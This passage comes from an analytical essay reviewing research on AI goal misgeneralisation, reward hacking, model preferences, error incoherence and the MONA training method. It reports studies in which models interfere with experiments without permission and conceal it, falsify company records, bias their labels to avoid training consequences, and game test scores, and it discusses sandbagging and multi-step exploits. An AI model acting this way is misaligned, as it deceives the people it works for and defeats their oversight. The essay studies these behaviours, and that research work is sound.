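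When they fitted this model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order mattered less than the example suggests. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The feature an agent picks up therefore seems to depend on details of the network and the environment, so applying the result to language models would be risky.

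*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a clear, though deliberately constructed, case in a language model. The model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every reward was correct, but the model learned to choose by the answer's position. Further training on unbiased questions undid the damage, though unevenly.

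The useless key is much less clearly a case of this kind. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B learned to associate keys with progress in games, but they did not train the model and can't check what earned it reward. The agent also still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of the runs with the useless key and no door, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised does badly by the original standard. The prompt for these grids explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model may sometimes have followed that instruction without checking whether there was a door, which would be a simpler explanation for some of the detours.

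### Inferring goals from behaviour

Even setting the prompt aside, it is hard to tell what an agent that fetches the key is pursuing. It might be keys, any unusual symbol, or whatever the instructions mention. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make this objection to behavioural measures in general. A mouse that runs to some cheese may be pursuing that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can keep adding such distinctions indefinitely. Goals are even harder to identify when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese, the one that moves away from it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. Measures such as MEG assume that the rest of the world does not respond to the agent, and calculating its responses quickly becomes impractical.

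Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the agent solves the problem. Different networks can pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes, so a probe trained on some of them may fail on others. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is searching for cheese, but a probe for "cheese" would find nothing. In a small experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that read the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, because those probes read a network's activity while it runs, not its weights.

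They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score measures how well a particular formal model fits the agent. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. The premise seems right, but it doesn't make all attributions equally good. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply going right. They ran further experiments in which the two explanations predicted different behaviour, and the results supported going right. One can always describe a goal more finely, but many of the finer distinctions don't change what the agent will do in the situations that matter.

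*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do when something changes, even if the observer knows the agent's goal and has complete records of its decisions and their results in one environment. This is true even if the agent always takes the action that is best according to its world model, and that model is right about the effects of every action in the recorded environment.

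In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two fifths of the patients have normal blood pressure, and among them A works for half and B works for all. The system now has to treat people who take another drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. Its choice depends on how it predicts the other three fifths will respond once their blood pressure is normal, which the records don't show. It might predict that A would work for none of them and B for two thirds. Then B would work for 80 per cent of all patients and A for 20 per cent. Or it might predict that A would work for all of them and B for none, so that A would work for 80 per cent of all patients and B for 40 per cent. Both world models fit the records perfectly but lead to opposite choices.

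Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. Roughly, the new condition must have been common enough in the old environment. If nine tenths of the patients had already had normal blood pressure, with the same response rates, B would be the better choice whatever the system expected of the other tenth. Records from several environments narrow the possibilities further. But if the system knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

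This doesn't contradict the proof by Richens and colleagues that one can recover a general agent's world model from its choices. Their proof assumes an engineer who can set the agent as many new goals as the procedure needs, while the observer here only has records of the agent pursuing one goal.

In practice the observer may not know the goal either. Bellot and colleagues point out that if an agent has learned a substitute for the goal its designers rewarded, and nothing is known about how the two are related, its past behaviour puts no limit on what it might do in a new environment. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun to find out which goal the agent had learned, because no number of recordings with the coin at the right-hand end of the level could have shown this.

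## Whether language models have consistent preferences that guide what they do

Researchers can also ask a language model directly which of two outcomes it prefers. Across thousands of such pairs, a model's answers are mostly consistent with each other, but it is much less clear whether the same preferences guide what it does when nobody is asking about them.

### Fitting a ranking to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They described two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, so that a tendency to choose the first option would cancel out.

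They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and adjusted these numbers until they matched the model's choices as closely as possible under the formula

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[ (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ].

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in utility into a probability. The probability is 0.5 when the utilities are equal and approaches 1 as x's advantage grows.

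Suppose a model chooses $5,000 over a coffee mug in 16 of 20 trials, and the mug over three hours of translating legal documents in 14 of 20. Let every variance be ½, so that the square root of the sum of any two is 1. The first result puts the money 0.84 above the mug, because Φ(0.84) = 0.80. The second puts the mug 0.52 above the translation, because Φ(0.52) = 0.70. If the translation has a utility of 0, the mug has 0.52 and the money 1.36. We can use these utilities to predict a choice that wasn't used to fit them. The model should choose the money over the translation with probability Φ(1.36) = 0.91, or about 18 times in 20.

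If the model instead chose the translation over the money in 14 of 20 trials, its preferences would form a cycle, and any ranking fitted to them would get at least one of the three results wrong. Researchers test for cycles by drawing random triples of outcomes and counting how many are cyclic. A model that picked a random winner for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic.

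Forced choices are a poor test of whether a model's preferences are complete, because the model must name an option even if it has no ranking for the pair. Completeness matters for the later section on shutdown. Mazeika and colleagues use how decisively the model answers as a proxy for completeness, but an even split could mean that the model is exactly indifferent, that it has no ranking for the pair, or that it always picks whichever option is labelled "A".

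### The claim that coherence rises with capability

Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted to the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for utilities fitted to random answers. Across the models, this accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Cyclic preferences became rarer as scores rose, falling below 1 per cent of triples for the largest models. More capable models also rated gambles more consistently, with the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing closer to the average utility of the two outcomes. Probes could predict the utilities from the internal activity of large models but hardly at all from that of the smallest.

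Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues made these comparisons by fitting a curve to the utility of each quantity of a good and finding quantities of different goods with equal utility. They also described futures in which a model's present preferences had been reversed. The larger the model, the more it tended to rank the reversal of a strong preference below that of a weak one. They add that this does not show that current models resist changes to their values.

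"Utility Engineering" proposes "utility control", or training a model to change its utilities directly. As a first attempt, the researchers used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to match the assembly's choices. The trained model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

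Training can evidently change the answers, but there is weaker evidence for the proposal's assumption that the answers come from something that also drives behaviour. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6 per cent of the time before the training and 30.0 per cent after it. These were still answers to hypothetical questions, and none of the models could bring about the outcome it chose.

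### Varying the outcomes by degrees

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little. The test on left-out pairs is stronger evidence than they allow, but those pairs involve the same 500 outcomes, so it can't show whether the preferences extend to new ones. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 statements from the original set and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable and three with more. They then compared each of the seven versions with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair.

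A consistent model should choose a statement at least as often when it describes a better outcome. Suppose a statement has seven versions, ordered from the worst outcome to the best, and a model chooses them over some other statement in 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent of trials. This sequence fails because the model chose the fifth version less often than the fourth. On average, only 59.5 per cent of sequences passed.

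| Share of sequences without a reversal | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Larger models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and the much smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 per cent. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning beat the largest without it.

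When the models had to choose between two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. The conflicts appeared only when the models compared each version with something else.

The pass rate is a rough measure, however, because one small dip fails a sequence while a flat sequence passes. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1 per cent of sequences passed but only 58.0 per cent showed a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. A flat sequence is still consistent, since a model may prefer every version of one statement to another, but it passes easily. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text passed just 10.1 per cent of the time, although 87.4 per cent of its sequences had a significant trend. The comparison between models therefore depends partly on how decisive they are. The finding that even the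 best model reversed itself in about a fifth of sequences seems more secure.

This can be reconciled with the earlier results. Two outcomes drawn at random from 500 are often far apart in a model's ranking, so the model needs little precision to order them the same way every time. It needs more for neighbouring versions of one statement, which are close together. Results also varied by subject, and with reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89 per cent for statements about life and species and 39 per cent for those about personal freedom. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem when models estimated a user's preferences. The prices the models gave for two items separately were often inconsistent with their direct comparison of the two.

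### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave choices a real consequence by having 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as converting temperatures, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, the models chose which of two questions to answer. In the third, they chose between professional tasks from different industries. To save money, the team cut off work on these professional tasks after 300 tokens (roughly words), but the models had not been warned.

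On the questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67) and preferences became stronger (0.51). This result, which comes from choices with consequences, supports Mazeika and colleagues. Part of the trend in cycles arises because weaker models often picked an option by its position. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, but the correlation between the models' ranks on the two measures weakened to −0.43, which could be chance. For the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a model that chooses by position is inconsistent whatever the cause. That is fair as a description of the model, but some of the improvement comes from less choosing by position rather than from the development of a system of values.

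Several preferences appeared in nearly every model. The models chose the shorter version of a task more readily when the task was tedious, and this aversion to tedium grew with capability. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. The models also favoured questions that the team calls "leisure". The team created these by letting models write freely, which mostly produced contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention, and then generating questions that would call for similar texts.

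Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences have no evident source in training. Developers sell models to do tedious work, and nothing obvious in training would teach a model to avoid real estate tasks. I find this plausible for tedium. Models might choose the shorter list just out of caution, since a longer one gives more chances for error, but then the strongest models should be the least averse to long lists. The leisure result is harder to interpret because a program wrote those questions while people wrote the others. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, so they may partly be responding to style. The team couldn't check where any preference came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

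Choices can also reveal preferences that a model describes wrongly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. If missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, a doctor should diagnose whenever the probability exceeds 20 per cent, because at that point 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. If a model starts diagnosing at 20 per cent, an observer can therefore infer that it treats a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some such weighting of the outcomes. But all of them had trouble stating the weighting that fitted their decisions, and adopting a different one on request. The second failure matters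 more for control, because an operator who writes the right priorities into a prompt may not get decisions that follow them.

Stated preferences may also fail to predict choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the outcomes predicted from the preferences models state with the outcomes of their actual choices in the final round, when there is no later round to plan for. The two differed most consistently in how much money the model itself would receive.

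### Offering preferred outcomes as an incentive

A person who prefers one prize to another will often work harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this holds for language models. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit rankings for seven models, with separate rankings for saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting government policies. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They were also almost perfectly ordered by number, so saving more people of a given nationality nearly always ranked above saving fewer. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, adds that the models again ranked lives by nationality, with people from sub-Saharan Africa well above those from Western Europe.

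The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once with a promised outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

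More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. Among the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, averaged across models, tasks and types of outcome. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 48.7 to 53.6, so a small effect is still possible. But when Zhou and Ackerman kept the outcome fixed and added an instruction to try hard, the text written with the instruction won 76.8 per cent of the time. When they told a model that it was "world-class", its text won 61.2 per cent of the time against text written when it was told it was "skilled".

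The researchers also checked whether something had hidden a real effect. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably help. The models had room to improve, because they wrote much better texts than usual when told to try hard. Their texts for highly ranked outcomes were no better than usual. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

### Whether this was a fair test

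Writing quality may be a poor measure of motivation. The models wrote texts the judges liked better when told to try hard, but this may have worked as an instruction about style. It made the incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. A model could care about the prize without inferring that it should write more. Zhou and Ackerman partly address this problem by also testing the models on mathematics, programming and science questions, where style doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The models did not reliably do better on these questions when a preferred outcome was at stake. A more direct test would measure visible effort, such as how many times the model measures each block in the experiments by Everitt and colleagues.

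The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, which was fictional, and may have treated its promise as irrelevant. The prompts for three of the four tasks told the model to focus solely on the subject of the text, which it could take as advice to ignore the prize. But the models did not ignore the promise altogether, because the promised outcome affected their writing when it was harmful. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against texts written with no cause at stake, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. This doesn't show that the models believed the promise, since they may have learned in training to respond badly to any mention of harm, whether or not they believed it. Disbelief would also weaken the evidence from the fitted rankings, because those choices, such as between $5,000 and a coffee mug, were hypothetical too.

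These objections weaken the case that models have no motives at all, but they do little to restore the assumption that a consistent ranking shows a motive. The more alarming readings of the 2025 results depend on that assumption.

### How a ranking can exist without a motive

Suppose the dispatcher for a fleet of delivery robots always sends medicine before flowers when both are waiting, and gives the same ranking whenever anyone asks. It may still plan the medicine's route no more carefully than the flowers'. Its ranking would then affect which job it does first, but not how well it does either.

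Language models rank options fairly consistently when researchers ask them to, though less so when the differences are fine. Their preferences also show in which tasks they take on, which isn't surprising because choosing a task closely resembles choosing between two descriptions. A model could have such preferences and still not translate a passage any better when a policy it prefers depends on the translation. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, measured models' preferences between various entities, then tested whether these influenced behaviour when the models weren't told to act on them. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

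For control, the preferences that matter most are those an agent acts on without being offered a choice, especially when doing so goes against its instructions or makes it do its task worse. Slama and colleagues similarly point out that a model can't sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in pursuit of its own goal unless its preferences influence its behaviour. Large models give a low rank to futures in which their values are reversed, but this doesn't yet show that they would act on that preference unprompted. A better test would be to give an agent the same job twice, telling it one of those times that finishing the job will lead to its retraining. If the agent then worked more slowly, made more mistakes or interfered with the retraining, and did so under many different wordings, its preference would be a problem for anyone trying to correct it.

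A preference that affects only the choice of task can still weaken oversight if the agent decides what to work on. Suppose a company asks an agent to review fifty possible faults in its accounts and investigate the ten that look most serious. An agent with the aversion to unwelcome answers that Wang and colleagues found might skip the faults its managers would least like to hear about, but investigate the ten it chose perfectly well.

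## Whether more capable models fail consistently or erratically

An agent that skips the same unwelcome faults every time it reviews a company's accounts is failing consistently, and running it ten times would produce ten reports with the same gaps. An agent that missed different faults on each run would be failing erratically, and its ten reports together would probably contain most of the faults that any one of them missed.

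Safety researchers have mostly worried about consistent failure, in which a very capable system steadily pursues the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues ask whether such systems might instead fail by taking actions that serve no goal. Their main finding is that the longer models reason and act, the more erratic their errors become.

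### Bias and variance

As in the earlier example of the robot that stops past the door, the team splits average squared error into a constant part, the squared bias, and a part that varies between attempts, the variance:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.03, so its error is 0.12 and its error incoherence is 0.25. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02, so its error is 0.03 and its error incoherence is 0.67. The larger model's answers are closer to correct on average and vary less. Its incoherence is higher only because squared bias fell by a larger factor than variance did.

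When an attempt can only pass or fail, error incoherence on a single test oddly rises as the model passes more often. If a model passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. Over many tests, the measure shows whether the model keeps failing the same ones. A model that always passes 80 tests out of 100 and always fails the other 20 has an incoherence of zero, while a model that passes each test four times in five also scores 80 per cent but has an incoherence of 0.8.

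Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), as well as safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their objective. They also attempted SWE-Bench, which involves repairing faults in real software. The researchers collected 30 answers to each question. They ran each of the 500 SWE-Bench tasks 30 times, stopping a run after 250 messages or one hour, and recorded which automated tests the code passed.

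### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and kind of task, and on SWE-Bench it also rose with the number of actions. On a safety question about being disconnected, one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

Difficulty could explain the link between long reasoning and incoherent errors, since a hard question may produce both. The team therefore split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length for that question. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. Splitting the SWE-Bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

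This comparison holds the difficulty of the question fixed, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered answers. An attempt may run long because the reasoning switched between several answers. Some questions may also have one answer that a short argument can justify and several that a long argument can make plausible, in which case the pattern would come partly from the questions. Another of the team's results suggests that length itself is not the cause. When they raised the reasoning budget, a setting that allows more reasoning on every question, scores improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

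Error incoherence did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The team sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on the easy groups and more incoherent on the hardest, where bias fell faster than variance. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest group. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

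A critical forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of the five groups and only slightly more incoherent on the fifth. The "Hot Mess" paper's abstract nevertheless highlights the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. The results do support the paper's weaker claim that making models larger is unlikely, by itself, to eliminate incoherence in their errors.

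*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. One part of the paper's reliability score averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. This value is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one it passes half the time. A more capable model can score lower on this part because it sometimes passes tasks that earlier models always failed.

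Averaging several attempts lowers error incoherence. The team collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the example above, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.02 to 0.005 and the incoherence from 0.67 to 0.33. Agents can rarely use this method directly, because actions such as delivering a parcel can't be averaged.

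### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues chose the objective themselves. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by taking short steps downhill, and recorded 20,000 of its descents. They trained small networks, with between 47 thousand and 5 million adjustable values, to predict the program's next step from its current position. Each network then made 4,096 descents of 2,048 steps from different starting points.

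The larger networks finished nearer the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Error incoherence also rose during a descent, although the smaller networks eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which limited their variance. The team concludes that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

This is hard to apply to AI agents because the recorded descents all had the same objective, so the networks had no wrong goal to learn. The CoinRun agents did have a wrong goal to learn (going right), and they usually failed in the same way when the coin moved. The forum post makes the related point that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different aim.

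The variance in this experiment is also unusual because it comes entirely from comparing different starting points. The networks wrote out their steps digit by digit and always chose the most likely digit, so two descents from the same point would have been identical. A network that always missed on the left when it started on the left, and on the right when it started on the right, would count as incoherent even though its errors would be predictable.

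### What error incoherence leaves out

Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. It does not measure whether the model is confused or works against itself, which is what "incoherent" ordinarily means. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, so its incoherence is close to 1, but it has hardly any error. The post's author argues that a system able to dominate humanity could easily score as more incoherent than people do.

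The objection is right about the measure. One of the researchers largely accepted it in a reply beneath the post and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence" without qualification, but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The team also softened its blog post. The team had called the results evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, and now calls them "a piece of evidence" for this. In the revised abstract, the team still predicts that AI systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

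That prediction has some merit. An agent with a settled wrong goal and the ability to pursue it should fail in the same direction each time, so scattered failures count against its having such a goal. But they are evidence only about the situations tested. An agent that behaved well whenever someone might be checking would show little bias on any benchmark, whatever it did elsewhere.

The paper also draws on a survey that its co-author Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Four people listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence and six more ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations. However, the people ranking coherence judged how well a single fixed set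 of goals explains an entity's behaviour, which is closer to preference coherence. A large company with many unrelated projects may rank low on this and still complete its projects reliably, so the survey doesn't confirm the measurements of error.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect erratic failures. A language model moves through a huge space of possible states, and only an extremely small fraction of all systems that do so optimise a fixed objective. According to the forum post, the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces those without difficulty. The argument does show that models won't become good at pursuing goals over long periods unless somebody trains them to, but AI companies are working hard to do so.

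Error incoherence also groups together failures with different causes. A coding agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or act without checking something it could easily have looked up. It may also have all the relevant information and still do the wrong thing. Researchers could separate these cases by rerunning the failures with small changes. If repeating the instruction just before the decisive step prevents a failure, the agent had probably lost track of it. If a prompt to look for more information prevents the failure, the agent had failed to check. Failures that persist after both changes are the most likely to come from a wrong objective, which better memory would not fix.

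*The Hot Mess of AI* divides bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objective was sound for the tasks they tested. For the robot that earns reward for every parcel it scans as delivered, the objective is the main problem. As the robot becomes more capable, its random mistakes should disappear while the flaw in its reward remains, so its failures should become more consistent. Hägele and colleagues accept this and therefore conclude that research on reward hacking has become relatively more important.

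### Much longer tasks

Models now do much longer tasks than in the summer of 2025, when a SWE-Bench run in this study lasted an hour at most. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. It estimates that the length of task the best models can manage doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its current task set includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

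Hägele and colleagues argue that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. Bias can build up too, and may do so faster. For example, a delivery robot might stray one centimetre to the left or right at random on every metre of its route, and also drift a tenth of a centimetre to the left each time. Over a long enough route, the drift would typically move the robot further off course than the random errors, which partly cancel out.

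| Distance | Total drift | Typical random straying | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 1 cm | 3 cm | 0.91 |
| 100 metres | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0.50 |
| 10 kilometres | 10 m | 1 m | 0.01 |

If errors simply added up like this, longer tasks would make failures more consistent, and even a slight constant tendency would eventually dominate. The rise in incoherence the team measured therefore needs another explanation.

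Random errors may lead to further errors. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed published records of 22 models attempting 108 tasks with real software, usually three times each. Where the same model had both succeeded and failed at a task, Lee compared the tools it used in each attempt with those used in most of the successful runs by other model families. Successful and failed attempts did not differ detectably during the first half of a run, but by the end the failed attempts had drifted further from the usual tools. After one unusual tool call, the chance that the next would also be unusual was 22.7 percentage points higher. Lee treats this drift as a cause of failure, but an agent may also turn to unusual tools because something has already gone wrong.

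The same records contain far more consistent failure than erratic failure. All three attempts failed in 65.0 per cent of model-task pairs, all three succeeded in 12.5 per cent, and results were mixed in 22.5 per cent. Counting each attempt only as a success or a failure gives an error incoherence of just 0.07 or so for the whole set, or about 0.10 after correcting for the small number of attempts. This fits poorly with the claim by Hägele and colleagues that errors on long tasks are mostly variance, though counting only success and failure hides the different ways an attempt can fail. Most of the consistent failures probably happened because the tasks were too hard, so they are not evidence of a wrong goal.

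A model that completes a day's work must either make very few serious mistakes or correct most of them. Either one reduces its total error, but doesn't determine how much of the remaining error is bias and how much is variance. Measuring that would require running current models dozens of times on tasks of that length, which is expensive.

### Repeated failures in newer models

Some newer models repeatedly fail in the same way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models from six companies in simulated workplaces and ran most scenarios 20 times per model. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them.

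The model's error incoherence was only 0.05 when judged by whether it interfered, which is what would matter to anyone relying on the experiment. It changed settings in some runs and code or data in others, so it might seem erratic to someone who compared its actions.

In another scenario, a company founder asks the model to help hide a payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.5 was much less predictable. It altered the records in 13 runs, but sometimes refused to help and sometimes disobeyed the founder by warning the investors.

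Lynch and colleagues also had models judge transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction because following it would distress AI systems or support mass surveillance. The judge had to label the refusing model compliant or non-compliant with the instruction, so "non-compliant" was always correct. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of 90 calls when told that training would discourage the behaviour in transcripts labelled non-compliant, and in 3.3 per cent when told that training would discourage the behaviour in those labelled compliant.

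An observer who mixed the two conditions without noticing that their prompts differed would find wrong labels in 39 per cent of calls, with no obvious pattern. If every transcript had these average rates, the error incoherence would be 0.61 for the mixture and 0.26 for the first condition alone. Errors that look random may therefore be systematic responses to something the observer has overlooked.

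These frequencies do not measure how often models behave like this in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined some of them against particular models. One of those models was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It is also unclear whether the judges were pursuing a goal that nobody had trained them to pursue, since Anthropic wants Claude to refuse harmful requests. But the study shows that a capable model can fail in the same direction over dozens of attempts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents pursued a better test score together for several days in July 2026.

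Safeguards that work against erratic failures can make consistent ones worse. If a judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time at random, a majority vote over three calls is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If it is wrong 74.4 per cent of the time, as Opus 4.8 was, the majority vote is wrong about 84 per cent of the time. A judge from another developer would have helped more here, since Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled 1.1 per cent of the same transcripts under the same stated consequence. However, the researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, so Gemini might do worse on a different set.

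## Training on short horizons with a supervisor's foresight

When designers notice that an agent is reward hacking, they usually correct the reward and retrain it. That works for the robot that leaves every parcel on the nearest doorstep, because customers complain. It fails if nobody can tell that anything is wrong, which may happen more often as agents learn strategies that people don't understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for such cases, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training optimizes one step at a time, so later rewards can't reinforce a step that sets up an exploit. A supervisor provides the foresight by judging how useful each step is likely to be.

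### Exploits that need one step or several

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user and gets a good rating. Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Suppose cameras at customers' doors check the delivery robot's scans. Turning a camera to the wall earns the robot no reward, but it can then scan parcels as delivered while they are still in its hold.

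MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking. The team argues that people can judge a single step more easily than a long plan, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead them. Over many steps, an agent can also tamper with the tools its supervisors rely on, or reach situations no person has seen. In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that single-step exploits usually do less harm, since designers can keep the steps small. This argument depends on the size of a step, because a step that lasted a whole day would be about as hard to judge as a long plan.

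### The two objectives

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)].

Here r(s, a) is the reward now, and E[v(s′)] is the total reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards. MONA favours the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the supervisor's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. Both objectives take the future into account. Ordinary training learns about it from the rewards that actually arrive later, while MONA relies on what the supervisor expects.

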